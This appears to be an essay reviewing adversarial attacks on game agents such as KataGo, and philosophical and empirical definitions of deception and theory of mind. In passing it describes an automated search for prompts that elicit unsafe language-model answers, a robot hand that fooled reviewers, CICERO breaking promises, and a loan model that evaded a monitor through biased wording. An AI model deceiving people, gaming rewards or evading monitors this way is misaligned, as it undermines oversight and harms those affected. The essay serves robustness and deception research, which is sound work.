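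*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses a method called MADRID to test TiZero, one of the best agents for a simulated football game. MADRID searches for starting situations that TiZero handles badly, instead of training an opponent to create them. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores the worst situation found so far for each cell and each of several reference policies. At each step, it slightly changes a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better the reference policy would have done from the same start. If the regret is higher than before, the new situation replaces the old one.

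MADRID produces a map of TiZero's mistakes across the pitch, including situations where it gets caught offside. Training an adversary tends to produce one attack at a time, as KataGo's developers found, so a method that collects many different failures could be valuable to anyone trying to defend an agent. But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, so some of the situations may never arise in a match, and an opponent would have to find a way to bring about the others.

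### When the victim is a partner

All the methods so far assume that one player's loss is the other's gain, or that the attacker stands outside the game. In a cooperative game, both players share a reward, and an adversary trained to minimize the victim's reward can succeed simply by refusing to cooperate.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. In *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, some agents trained to work badly with each other stood in front of the plates so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. We learn nothing about the partner from this, because no cook could do well with the plates blocked.

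Their solution is to require the adversary to be a sensible partner for somebody. Write $U(\pi_v, \pi_a)$ for the shared reward when the victim follows $\pi_v$ and the adversary follows $\pi_a$. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\pi_a} U(\pi_v, \pi_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_a \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi'$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the most reward alongside $\pi'$.

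A small game illustrates the condition. Two players each choose left or right, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second player may also quit, which costs a point. If the victim always goes left, an unrestricted adversary quits. The restricted adversary can't, because quitting is never the best reply to any partner. It goes right instead, which would be the best reply to a partner who also went right. The victim can learn from this adversary to choose each side half the time, which scores 0.5 on average with any partner who doesn't quit. No change of policy would help it against one who does.

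In a zero-sum game, the condition makes no difference, because the policy that hurts the victim most also benefits the adversary most. That policy is therefore a best response to the victim. KataGo's adversary gives up most of the board, but that is a sensible way to play against KataGo.

Checking every possible partner would be infeasible in a large game, so Lauffer and colleagues train a single partner, called a manipulator. They train the adversary only to cooperate well with the manipulator. They train the manipulator to steer the adversary's learning so that the adversary does as badly as possible with the victim. This training uses a calculation of how a change in the manipulator's policy would affect the adversary's next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

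In one *Overcooked* kitchen, the victim scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The victim's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Either direction works well if both cooks use it, but the victim couldn't adapt to the adversary's convention.

In a second game, a victim seemed robust to one attack but did badly against another. Two agents collect coloured coins and score when they collect the same colour, but neither can see the other's position. The victim, trained by self-play, scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 with an adversary of the kind just described. Another adversary, trained to cooperate well with a different agent but badly with the victim, cut the victim's score to 0.16.

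### What the sample supports

The table compares the cases beyond KataGo's cyclic attack.

| Victim | Strength | What the attacker could do | Was the attacker otherwise weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero at Go, 800 visits | Top-200 professional or better | Look up the victim's move probabilities | Unclear |
| KataGo, under 50 visits | Below the best humans | Add two moves to the board | No opponent involved |
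| *Street Fighter* agents | Mostly weaker than the built-in opponent | Practise against a frozen victim | Unclear, but simple human tactics also worked |
| TiZero at football | Among the best football agents | Choose the starting situation | No opponent involved |
| *Overcooked* agent | Plays well with its copy | Practise with a frozen victim | Plays well with its manipulator |

The first victim is the only one that may have been superhuman, and none of the attackers has had the full test for non-transitivity that the cyclic adversary passed. KataGo and the Go programs that share its flaw remain the clearest cases of superhuman agents with this kind of weakness.

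Published results also favour successful attacks. A researcher who trains an adversary and fails to beat the victim has little to report, because the training may have been too short or the attack badly chosen. So we can't estimate from the published cases what proportion of strong agents have such weaknesses. The cases do show that an agent can have them despite good results against ordinary opponents, or even against a varied training population.

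The victims also didn't learn while the attackers prepared, so these experiments can't show how much adapting would help. Kujur's experiment is a partial exception, because the victim kept learning after the attacker started removing its moves, but the victim didn't recover.

### From games to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues argue that if even KataGo fails badly, a wide range of other AI systems probably will too. The number of cases alone would not justify this conclusion, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far above human level, while AI systems in broader fields such as language were still below human level at many tasks. It had trained in a competitive game, where one would expect opponents to expose its mistakes. It also searches ahead before it acts, and they note that similar techniques can make other systems more robust.

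Language models have improved a great deal since Wang and colleagues wrote this in 2023, but the argument doesn't depend on those models being weak. KataGo was superhuman and still failed, so greater capability alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The argument is less convincing as a prediction of how easy other systems will be to attack. The cyclic adversary could play a million games against a fixed opponent and learn from a clear result each time. Attacking a system may be much harder for someone who can't run a private copy of it or can't tell when an attack has worked.

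Samvelyan gives some direct evidence from outside games by applying a search similar to MADRID's to language models. The search evolves a varied collection of prompts that lead a model to give unsafe or otherwise unwanted answers. According to Samvelyan, the method has helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Like an adversary in Go, the attacker uses only the ordinary means of interacting with the system, which in this case is writing text.

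The newer experiments mostly extend the argument to other situations within games. Lauffer and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that an AI system could fail with a cooperative partner who merely has different habits, which matters for systems meant to work alongside people. Kujur compares deleting moves to a robot joint breaking or an agent losing access to a software service. Both comparisons are plausible, but the agents in these experiments cooked simulated meals and played miniature poker, and they were far less capable than the systems the argument is meant to cover.

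## Does the adversary model its opponent, and what does it model?

The adversary that beats KataGo models its opponent by running KataGo's own network during search to predict KataGo's next move. But nothing in its design represents KataGo's beliefs about the board. The humanoid adversary has no built-in opponent model and maps its observations directly to movements.

### Four kinds of exploiter

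A player that keeps beating KataGo by capturing rings might be following a habit, a fixed rule that gives a move for every position. A habit can be elaborate and can respond to what the opponent does, but it doesn't forecast the opponent's next move, as a move predictor does. An evaluation record holds the opponent's estimates of who is winning, such as KataGo's 99% win estimate. A belief model represents what the opponent takes to be true, separately from what is true. For example, it might represent that KataGo treats a ring as safe when the ring is doomed.

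All four could win the same games, so win rates can't tell them apart. The table gives an observation that could.

| What the exploiter has | What would distinguish it from the row above |
|---|---|
| Habit | |
| Move predictor | Its move changes when someone alters the forecast and leaves the board alone |
| Evaluation record | It treats two opponents differently when they make the same moves but disagree about who is winning |
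| Belief model | It treats two opponents differently when they make the same moves and the same estimates for different reasons |

Suppose two Go programs both ignore a threat to a ring. Program A rates the ring as safe and its own chance of winning as 99%. Program B rates the ring as lost and its chance as 5%, and plays elsewhere because it has no better move. A move predictor has no basis yet for distinguishing the two programs. An exploiter with a record of their evaluations can distinguish them, and might predict that Program B will resign soon.

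Now suppose that Program C also ignores the threat and estimates 99%. Unlike Program A, it correctly rates the ring as lost, but wrongly expects to capture an even larger group on the other side of the board. An exploiter with a belief model could tell A from C, which it couldn't do from an evaluation record, and could set a trap for C around the larger group.

An evaluation record and a belief model overlap, since the opponent's estimate of who is winning is itself a belief. In practice, they differ because a belief model includes what the opponent is wrong about. A single player can also have several of these at once, as a strong human player probably does.

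### Where the known adversaries fit

Gleave and colleagues trained the humanoid adversary by trial and error. During a game, its network receives observations and outputs joint movements, without running any copy of the victim. The training algorithm, PPO, also learns to estimate how well the adversary is doing, and this estimate depends on how the victim tends to respond. But PPO uses it only to adjust the policy during training. By design, then, the humanoid adversary is a habit, though its network might have learned some prediction of the victim internally. (The masked-runner test doesn't settle this, because it changed what the runner saw and left the adversary alone.)

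The Go adversary's search, A-MCTS, draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network. When KataGo plays without search, this network predicts its moves exactly, apart from the effect of some averaging over rotated boards. The adversary therefore wins with an opponent model, but it did not have to learn the model because its programmers supplied it.

Gray-box access would also have let the adversary read KataGo's estimates of who was winning. The standard version of A-MCTS uses the adversary's own network for these estimates instead. A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's whole search, uses KataGo's estimates indirectly because that search relies on KataGo's value network, but it passes only the chosen move back to the adversary's search. Neither version compares KataGo's estimates with the adversary's own, so the adversary has no explicit belief model.

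The adversary's network may contain a second move predictor. Wang and colleagues built their attack on KataGo's training method, which teaches a network to predict the opponent's next move as a side task. If they kept that task, the adversary's network also learned to predict KataGo's replies, though they don't report how well. The predictor wouldn't be used directly to choose moves, but it would share most of its layers with the output that is.

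### How much does the prediction matter?

The clearest evidence that modeling the opponent helps is the pass attack's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits, which rose from 15% to 88% once the adversary simulated KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues changed only the predictor, so the better forecast must account for the gain. Accurate prediction helps only while the opponent still makes the mistake being exploited, and against KataGo with 16 visits the adversary rarely won even with the better forecast.

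The atari adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained won 81% of its games with search and 13% without it. Without search, the adversary plays directly from its own policy network and makes no predictions using KataGo's. Ordinary weak play would win practically no games against KataGo, so the adversary's policy network can sometimes carry out the whole attack without predicting its opponent's moves.

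Switching off the search also stops the adversary from looking ahead at its own moves, which would hurt almost any Go program, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the predictor alone. A cleaner test would keep the search running but draw the opponent's replies from another network.

The 13% also doesn't show that the adversary could have learned the attack without a predictor. Its policy network learned by imitating the results of searches that used KataGo's network as the predictor throughout training, so the policy already reflected whatever those predictions contributed. The humanoid adversary is better evidence that an exploiter can both learn and carry out an attack without a predictor, although its victim didn't look ahead.

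### Does exploiting a false belief require representing it?

It is tempting to argue from the adversary's success to something inside it:

1. KataGo falsely believes that its ring is safe.
2. The adversary wins because of this false belief.
3. Training selected the adversary's moves because they exploit the false belief.
4. Therefore, the adversary represents the false belief.

The first premise is acceptable if "belief" just means an estimate that guides KataGo's moves, but it is less clear that the estimate is about the ring. Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn, namely cyclic shapes. If that is literally right, KataGo has no estimate about rings as such and merely misjudges boards that contain them. But parts of its network do react to whether a ring is complete, so the problem may be that it misjudges what the shape implies.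 Its estimate is badly wrong on either reading.

The second premise is well supported, since KataGo could often have won by saving its ring, and the pass attack stopped working once a patch prevented early passes.

The trouble starts with the word "because" in the third premise. Training favours moves that lead to wins, and against KataGo these are moves that exploit its mistake. But training can find such moves without identifying the mistake. Suppose the adversary has just moved and the position is now $x$. Its chance of winning is

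$$Q(x) = \sum_r \pi_v(r \mid x)\, V(x_r)$$

where $\pi_v(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the victim makes reply $r$, and $V(x_r)$ is the adversary's chance of winning after that reply. The victim's own estimate of the position doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the adversary's results only through the victim's replies.

Suppose KataGo ignores a threat to its ring 90% of the time because it rates the ring as safe. Another program correctly rates the ring as in danger, but a software bug makes it ignore the threat equally often. If the adversary wins 95% of the time when the victim ignores the threat and never wins otherwise, its chance of winning against either program is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. As long as the two programs also play alike in other positions, training against either will have the same effect on the adversary, even though only KataGo misjudges the ring.

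The conclusion doesn't follow, because a player can become adapted to an opponent's mistake without representing it. The hand-written "Edge" script won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, yet nothing in the script could represent KataGo's evaluation of the position.

People wrote the script after watching the trained adversary, so the understanding may have been in their heads. But trial and error can also produce a strategy that fits an opponent without anyone understanding anything. A player could arrive at "always paper" against the rock-heavy program this way.

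### Could the network encode the error anyway?

The conclusion may still be true even though this argument for it fails. A defender could reply that the adversary's network has to judge when KataGo will leave a ring undefended, and that computing something close to KataGo's own mistaken estimate is one efficient way to do this. Training might have produced such a computation without anyone programming it. The side task of predicting KataGo's next move would make this more likely.

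Researchers could look for a model of the opponent in the adversary's network with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. The obvious quantity to look for is KataGo's estimate of whether a ring of stones is safe. The probe would have to distinguish this estimate from whether the ring really is safe and from what KataGo will do next, since both would also be useful for the adversary's network to encode.

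Most positions can't show whether the adversary's network tracks the real situation or KataGo's evaluation of it, because that evaluation is usually right. The pairs of boards that Wang and colleagues used to study KataGo's activations might show this, because breaking the ring of stones hardly changed the real situation but greatly changed many KataGo networks' evaluations. If the adversary's network tracks KataGo's evaluation, its activations should differ between the two boards in a way that follows that evaluation. Wang and colleagues report running these boards through various KataGo networks but not through the adversary's.

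A successful probe would also need a control, since any Go network might contain enough general information about rings for a probe to predict KataGo's estimate. One suitable control is an early KataGo checkpoint from the adversary's curriculum, which has the same 6 blocks and 96 channels as the adversary. If a probe worked equally well on that checkpoint, its success on the adversary would not show any special effect of training against KataGo.

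The researchers would then need to show that the adversary uses the information. They could alter the activations so that the encoded estimate changed from "safe" to "in danger", and check whether the adversary hurried to capture the ring before KataGo could defend it. Good test positions would come from lost games in which the adversary had time to capture a ring but let it escape. If the adversary's moves stayed the same, it would be encoding the information without using it.

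Even success on all these tests would establish only an implicit evaluation record. To find a belief model, researchers would need to show that the network encodes which group KataGo misjudges, separately from its own assessment of that group. Accurate predictions of the result are not enough. In a sample of 250 games, the pass adversary's network predicted just before the end that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%, while KataGo predicted its own victory with near certainty. But a network can predict the winner correctly without encoding that its opponent predicts a different result.

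### Replacing the victim mid-game

Suppose that halfway through a game, after the adversary has surrounded a ring, someone replaces KataGo without announcing it. The replacement is an identical copy except that it judges rings correctly.

An exploiter that repeats a learned attack without modeling its opponent will keep trying to capture the opponent's ring of stones, even when that opponent otherwise plays like the original victim but can save the ring. The exploiter will lose, then set up the same attack in the next game.

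A move predictor that still queries the old KataGo does no better, because it keeps predicting that the opponent will ignore the threat. If it queries the twin's network instead, it predicts the defense, and the search no longer favors the attack. The exploiter then needs another plan, which predicting the defense doesn't provide.

An exploiter with an up-to-date evaluation record could notice the change before the twin made a move, because the estimate for the surrounded ring would have dropped sharply from 99%. It could also search for other positions where the twin's estimate looked wrong. With an out-of-date record, it would miss the change, just as an exploiter playing from habit would.

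A belief model could help even without access to the twin's network. After watching the twin defend, the exploiter could infer that this opponent recognises threats to rings. It would then expect defenses against rings of other shapes and sizes, but would have no reason to think the twin had stopped making unrelated mistakes, so it might try the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones.

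Real experiments have come close to this one, but they replaced the victim between games. The table compares each adversary's results against the victim it trained on with its results against a replacement. None of the Go victims used search.

| Adversary | Original victim | Replacement | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid blocker | Runner | Runner retrained against this blocker | 87% | About 10% |
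| Pass adversary | KataGo | An older KataGo network | 99.9% | About 22% |
| Cyclic adversary | KataGo | KataGo's May 2023 network, hardened against rings | 100% | 5.9% |

None of these adversaries found a new way to win when its usual one failed. The Go adversaries probably had correct predictions of their opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues cite the poor results against other KataGo networks as a reason to doubt that a better model of human opponents would help. That reasoning makes sense only if the adversary could consult the network it was playing in those tests. If so, these adversaries, like the move predictor with up-to-date access, had a correct forecast but no other plan.

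The cyclic adversary also lost some of its old skill when it learned a new attack. After further training against hardened networks, its win rate against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. A player that represented each program's weaknesses could in principle have kept both attacks and chosen between them. However, an adversary can beat several opponents without telling them apart. In the nine rounds of attack and defense run by Tseng and colleagues, new adversaries kept beating all the earlier victims, even though games against those victims had dropped out of the training data. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the newer attacks also work on older victims.

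These failures are good evidence that the adversaries don't adapt, but weaker evidence about what their networks encode. Each adversary faced one frozen victim at a time, so training never rewarded it for detecting a change of opponent. Its network could represent one program's mistake in detail and still be useless against the next program.

### A human who can say what the program gets wrong

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games, can explain the plan he follows. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker lures the program into forming a ring, surrounds it and makes the capture certain "before the victim realizes it is in danger and defends". The attacker must also hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

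The plan refers directly to what the program has and hasn't recognised, unlike the adversary's training objective. An attacker can also use it to decide what to do when the details change. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move, by ordinary standards, was to fill the last gap in its own ring. In a game where the program started with nine extra stones, those stones already surrounded his inner group. His own encirclement later had so many holes that the program could easily have escaped, but he still captured the ring.

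His win against the December 2023 network suggests even more strongly that he had a belief model, because he disguised his last threat to the ring, choosing a move partly for how the program would interpret it. But he had failed many times before that win, so having such a model did not immediately tell him which rings would still work.

Pelrine also doesn't need to know why KataGo misjudges rings, only that it treats them as safe. Wu's theory that the network counts the same liberties twice may turn out to be wrong, but the attack would work just as well.

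### Agents built to model others

Some programs model other agents by design. In Bayesian opponent modelling, a player starts with a list of possible opponent types and a probability for each. After seeing the opponent make moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in positions $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it updates the probability of type $k$:

$$P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(k) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

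Here $\pi_k$ is the policy of type $k$. The player then chooses whatever does best against the updated mixture of types.

Such a player could detect the twin in the thought experiment. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that it is facing the twin. The twin defends a threatened ring 95% of the time, and the original KataGo does so 10% of the time, perhaps by accident. After one defense, the probability of the twin is

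$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.33$$

and after a second it is about 0.83. The player can therefore change its strategy within a game. If the list contains only policies, this is still a move predictor, though one that can switch between forecasts. It becomes a belief model if the types differ in what they take to be true, for example in whether they count a ring's liberties correctly.

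Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to build models of other agents from their movements in small grid worlds. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. In one experiment, agents with a limited field of view had to reach a star before going to their favourite object. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached the star. ToMnet learned to predict that an agent would change course if it could see the swap and would otherwise head for the object's old location.

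That prediction depends on the difference between where the object is and where the agent last saw it. A network might still make it with a rule about behaviour, such as "agents go to where they last saw the object". The researchers therefore also trained a version to predict where an agent believed each object was, with the beliefs that agents had learned to report as training data. This version has an explicit output for another agent's beliefs, which the Go adversary lacks. But ToMnet only observes other agents and doesn't have to beat them.

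Poker programs track probabilities over hidden cards, such as the probability that an opponent holds a pair of aces. These probabilities describe the cards, not what the opponent believes. Some programs also track what the opponent could infer about their own cards. ReBeL, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, searches over "public belief states", which include the probabilities that an outside observer who knew both players' strategies would assign to each player's possible hands.

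The player in the earlier example has a strong hand 20% of the time and bets with every strong hand and half of the weak ones. An opponent who knows this strategy should conclude from a bet that the player has a strong hand with probability 1/3. If the player does have a strong hand, a program that tracks both the hand and this probability represents the truth separately from the opponent's uncertainty about it. That comes close to a belief model, but the opponent it models is an ideal one who reasons correctly from a known strategy. The program doesn't represent the actual opponent's particular mistakes.

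### Why Go leaves only errors of evaluation

Go has no hidden information, and KataGo receives the whole board, the recent moves and the rules in force. An opponent therefore can't win by concealing facts about the position, and KataGo can only be wrong about what follows from them. In the pass attack it misjudges how the game will be scored, in the cyclic attack it misjudges whether a ring of stones will survive, and in the gift attack it overlooks that a rule will forbid a recapture two moves later.

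A Go player can't see how the opponent chooses moves. KataGo's search assumes that its opponent plays like KataGo, but the adversary doesn't. This assumption wouldn't harm a program that evaluated positions perfectly. A winning position in Go is winning against every possible reply, so such a program could stay ahead without predicting its opponent. The false assumption makes KataGo lose games only because its evaluations are also wrong.

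An attacker who knows exactly how a fixed opponent will respond in every position doesn't need to know what the opponent believes. The same is true in poker if the attacker also tracks the hidden cards. A model of the opponent's beliefs is useful when the attacker has to predict the opponent's response to something new. Pelrine had to do this while playing, because he could not compute the output of KataGo's network himself. The Go adversary could query the network on any position, and although the outputs didn't include the effects of KataGo's search, they were usually good enough for the adversary to win.

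## Do these wins count as deception or as evidence of theory of mind?

Wang and colleagues write that their adversaries "trick" KataGo into blunders, and that the cyclic attack starts by "coaxing" it into building a ring. These words, when used about a person, suggest a plan to make somebody believe something false. But Wang and colleagues also expect the adversary's search to be "continually surprised" by other Go programs, which only means that its predictions will be wrong. Whether "trick" means more than causing a wrong prediction depends on what deception is.

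### Deception with and without intent

Biologists often use a functional definition of deception, because many of the animals they study can't plausibly intend anything. Behaviour is functionally deceptive if it benefits one party by causing another to make a mistake. Some object to requiring a benefit. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, wants a definition that includes white lies. Intentional deception is narrower, since the deceiver has to act in order to cause a false belief.

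AI researchers have borrowed from both traditions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey called *AI Deception*, take the functional side. One party sends a signal, and another forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The action benefits the sender, or could.
- The action is a rational response to the belief, allowing for limited powers of reasoning.
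- The belief conflicts with the sender's own.

The survey wants to avoid attributing intentions to machines, though its last condition still attributes a belief to the sender.

Ward and colleagues instead defined belief and intention by behaviour, so that researchers can test for them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to an alternative, so that it would no longer prefer that policy if the outcome were guaranteed either way. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition and S does not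 believe it.

Their example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the army knows which. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

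In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3 points, so by the test above it defends in order to prevent the attack. The enemy acts just as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, so by this definition the weak army deceives it.

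### The bait, the pass and the fall

The table applies these ideas to the attacks described earlier and to a poker bluff.

| | Needs the other side to make a mistake | The other side acts reasonably on a false belief | Fits Ward and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait group in the cyclic attack | Yes | Yes, if an evaluation counts as a belief | Depends on the alternative policy |
| Pass attack | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on the alternative policy |
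| Fallen humanoid | Yes | No | No |
| Bluff in equilibrium | No | The belief can be correct | Yes |

All three attacks are deceptive in the broad functional sense, but so is the hand-written "Edge" script, which often beat KataGo's network by playing random moves near the edge of the board. We can therefore infer very little about a player's internal processes from the fact that it is deceptive in this sense.

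The pass attack best fits the conditions of Chen and colleagues. KataGo estimates that it has won, and passing is sensible in a won game. The adversary's network predicts that KataGo has lost, so the two estimates conflict, as the definition requires.

The bait in the cyclic attack doesn't misrepresent anything, because the stones really are dead by normal standards. KataGo's mistake is to misjudge the ring it builds around them, and it misjudged rings long before this adversary existed. The adversary creates a position in which that mistake can lose the game, which is closer to exploiting a weakness than to lying.

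Ward and colleagues' definition is harder to apply to Go. To test whether KataGo believes its ring is safe, we have to ask what it would do if it observed that the ring was in danger, but it already sees the whole board. The nearest substitute is to let it search until it finds the danger. It then usually defends the ring, so "false belief" seems a fair description.

Intention is harder to judge. The weak army has an obvious honest alternative, which is to retreat. A Go move hides nothing and asserts nothing, so there is no obvious honest alternative, and the verdict depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Suppose KataGo were certain to pass at a given moment. The pass adversary would still need its stray stones, because they stop KataGo's area from counting. So compared with a player that leaves them out, it doesn't place them to cause the pass. But compare it with a player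 that puts its stray stones where KataGo would normally bother to capture them. If the pass were guaranteed, that placement would work just as well, so by this comparison the adversary does choose its own placement to cause the pass.

The fallen humanoid makes the runner lose without causing any false belief that is easy to name. The runner falls over because of what it sees, but falling over isn't a reasonable response to anything it might believe about a blocker. *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) argues that deception is a form of mimicry and need not involve signals. On that account, the humanoid could deceive without signaling, but it would still have to mimic something, and its contorted body doesn't obviously do so. Its effect on the runner is more like that of a bright light in a driver's eyes.

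None of this shows that an adversary acts in order to cause a false belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) sort deception into three levels, adapting a scheme Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. Camouflage is passive deception, since a stick insect can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, as does a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone's state of mind. To tell conditioned from tactical deception, Smith et al. suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on whining, the behaviour is probably conditioned.

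The humanoid blocker belongs in the same category as the opossum. The Go adversary doesn't fit the scheme well. It goes beyond a conditioned response, because it chooses moves during the game by predicting how KataGo will reply. But tactical deception aims to influence what the other party thinks, and the adversary predicts only KataGo's next move.

### Why a bluff is different

The poker player in the earlier example has a strong hand 20% of the time and bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. We assume that weak hands win nothing unless the player bets and the opponent folds. If the player never bluffs, an opponent who knows this folds to every bet, so the player wins the 100-chip pot on 20% of hands, an average of 20 chips a hand.

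Now suppose the player also bets with an eighth of the weak hands, which is 10 hands in every 100. If the opponent always folds, the player wins 100 chips on 30 hands, or 30 chips a hand. If the opponent always calls, the player wins 200 chips with each strong hand and loses 100 with each bluff:

$$\frac{20 \times 200 - 10 \times 100}{100} = 30$$

The opponent can't do better by mixing calls and folds. The bluffs add 10 chips a hand even against someone who knows the strategy exactly and makes no mistakes. This opponent correctly believes that one bet in three is a bluff, but can't tell which bets are bluffs.

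The enemy in the war game is in the same position. It is right nine times out of ten and has no better policy. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it is still deceived when the army is weak, because acting as if the army were strong counts as believing that it is. One could reply that the enemy only made a sensible bet and lost.

The cyclic attack depends on a mistake by the opponent, and it would lose badly to one that judged ring-shaped groups correctly. Bluffing at the right frequency is part of perfect play in poker, whereas the bait group is terrible play in Go that happens to work against KataGo.

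Computing a bluff doesn't require a model of the opponent's mind either. Counterfactual regret minimization calculates how often to bluff by adding up regrets, and the calculation doesn't use the idea of misleading anyone.

### How surveys of AI deception count game players

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also called *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Three of their main examples are game-playing programs. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed professionals into folding. AlphaStar sent forces to places in *StarCraft II* as a feint. CICERO, Meta's program for the alliance-building game *Diplomacy*, promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum*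 (2025) repeats the last two examples.

The attacks on KataGo more closely resemble another case that Park and colleagues discuss. OpenAI researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand when human reviewers thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. Park and colleagues accept that the system was not explicitly aware of the reviewers and say that the deception came from how it was trained. By that standard, the Go adversaries would also count as deceptive, provided that KataGo can have false beliefs.

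Many people would object that deception requires an intention. Park and colleagues answer that the false beliefs in their examples are no coincidence, because they systematically promote whatever outcome the training rewarded. That answer is enough for their purpose of identifying risks, because a person who loses money to a false impression loses the same amount whether or not the machine intended to create it.

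Another objection is that this behaviour is part of the game. Poker players know that a bet may be a bluff, and a feint in *StarCraft* breaks no promise. I think CICERO differs from the other two because it made promises in plain English and its developers had tried to make it honest.

Smith and colleagues, who want to build detectors for AI deception, raise the most practical objection. They discuss a model that learned to evaluate loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a reflex. A detector that recognises one mechanism might miss the other, so counting both as deception could make a test of the detector meaningless. A test set that included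 both the fallen humanoid and CICERO as examples of deception would have the same problem.

### Reading behaviour or reading minds

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Stories of chimpanzees deceiving each other seemed to suggest that they do. Povinelli and Vonk argue in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that no such story can settle the question.

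Their argument starts from the deceiver's goal, which is to get another animal to do something, such as walk away from food. To do this, the deceiver has to know how its own behaviour affects the other animal's behaviour. Anyone who says that the deceiver reasons about the other animal's mind must also credit it with this knowledge. Since this knowledge could explain the deception by itself, the story gives no reason to assume that the deceiver reasons about minds too.

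Povinelli and Vonk apply the same argument to experiments. Hare, Call and Tomasello let a subordinate chimpanzee compete for hidden food with a dominant one. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen where it was. Understanding that seeing leads to knowing would explain this, but so would a rule about behaviour, such as staying away from food that the dominant was facing when someone hid it. In a further control, a different dominant, who had not been there when the food was hidden, came through the door. The rule covers this case too if it adds that animals that were absent don't go for the food. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

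*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game by Kaminski and colleagues in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing among three buckets. Two held food, but the competitor had seen only one of them being filled. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzees avoided the bucket that the competitor had seen being filled. The game tested whether chimpanzees simply avoid any food that a rival has ever looked at.

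Povinelli and Vonk propose a different kind of test. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves it in the dark and a blue one it can see through. It then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begs only from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be following a rule about how people in buckets behave, because it had never seen any before. It must have used its own experience of seeing.

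In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano and colleagues (2019) ran a version of this test on great apes and measured where the apes looked. The apes appeared to use what they had learned about a barrier to anticipate how someone would act on a false belief. Another study found the opposite in dogs, according to its title, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*.

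Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that even this test is open to the same objection as the earlier ones. A chimpanzee might, for instance, notice that it can't do much with the red bucket on and expect the same of others, without any concept of seeing. Andrews would rather test whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves strangely.

### Which of these tests could game agents take?

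A turn-taking game like Kaminski's is easy to program, and so is a change of competitor, which is close to replacing KataGo in the middle of a game. But an agent trained on either test would learn the right rule by trial and error, so it would have to first encounter the test after training had ended.

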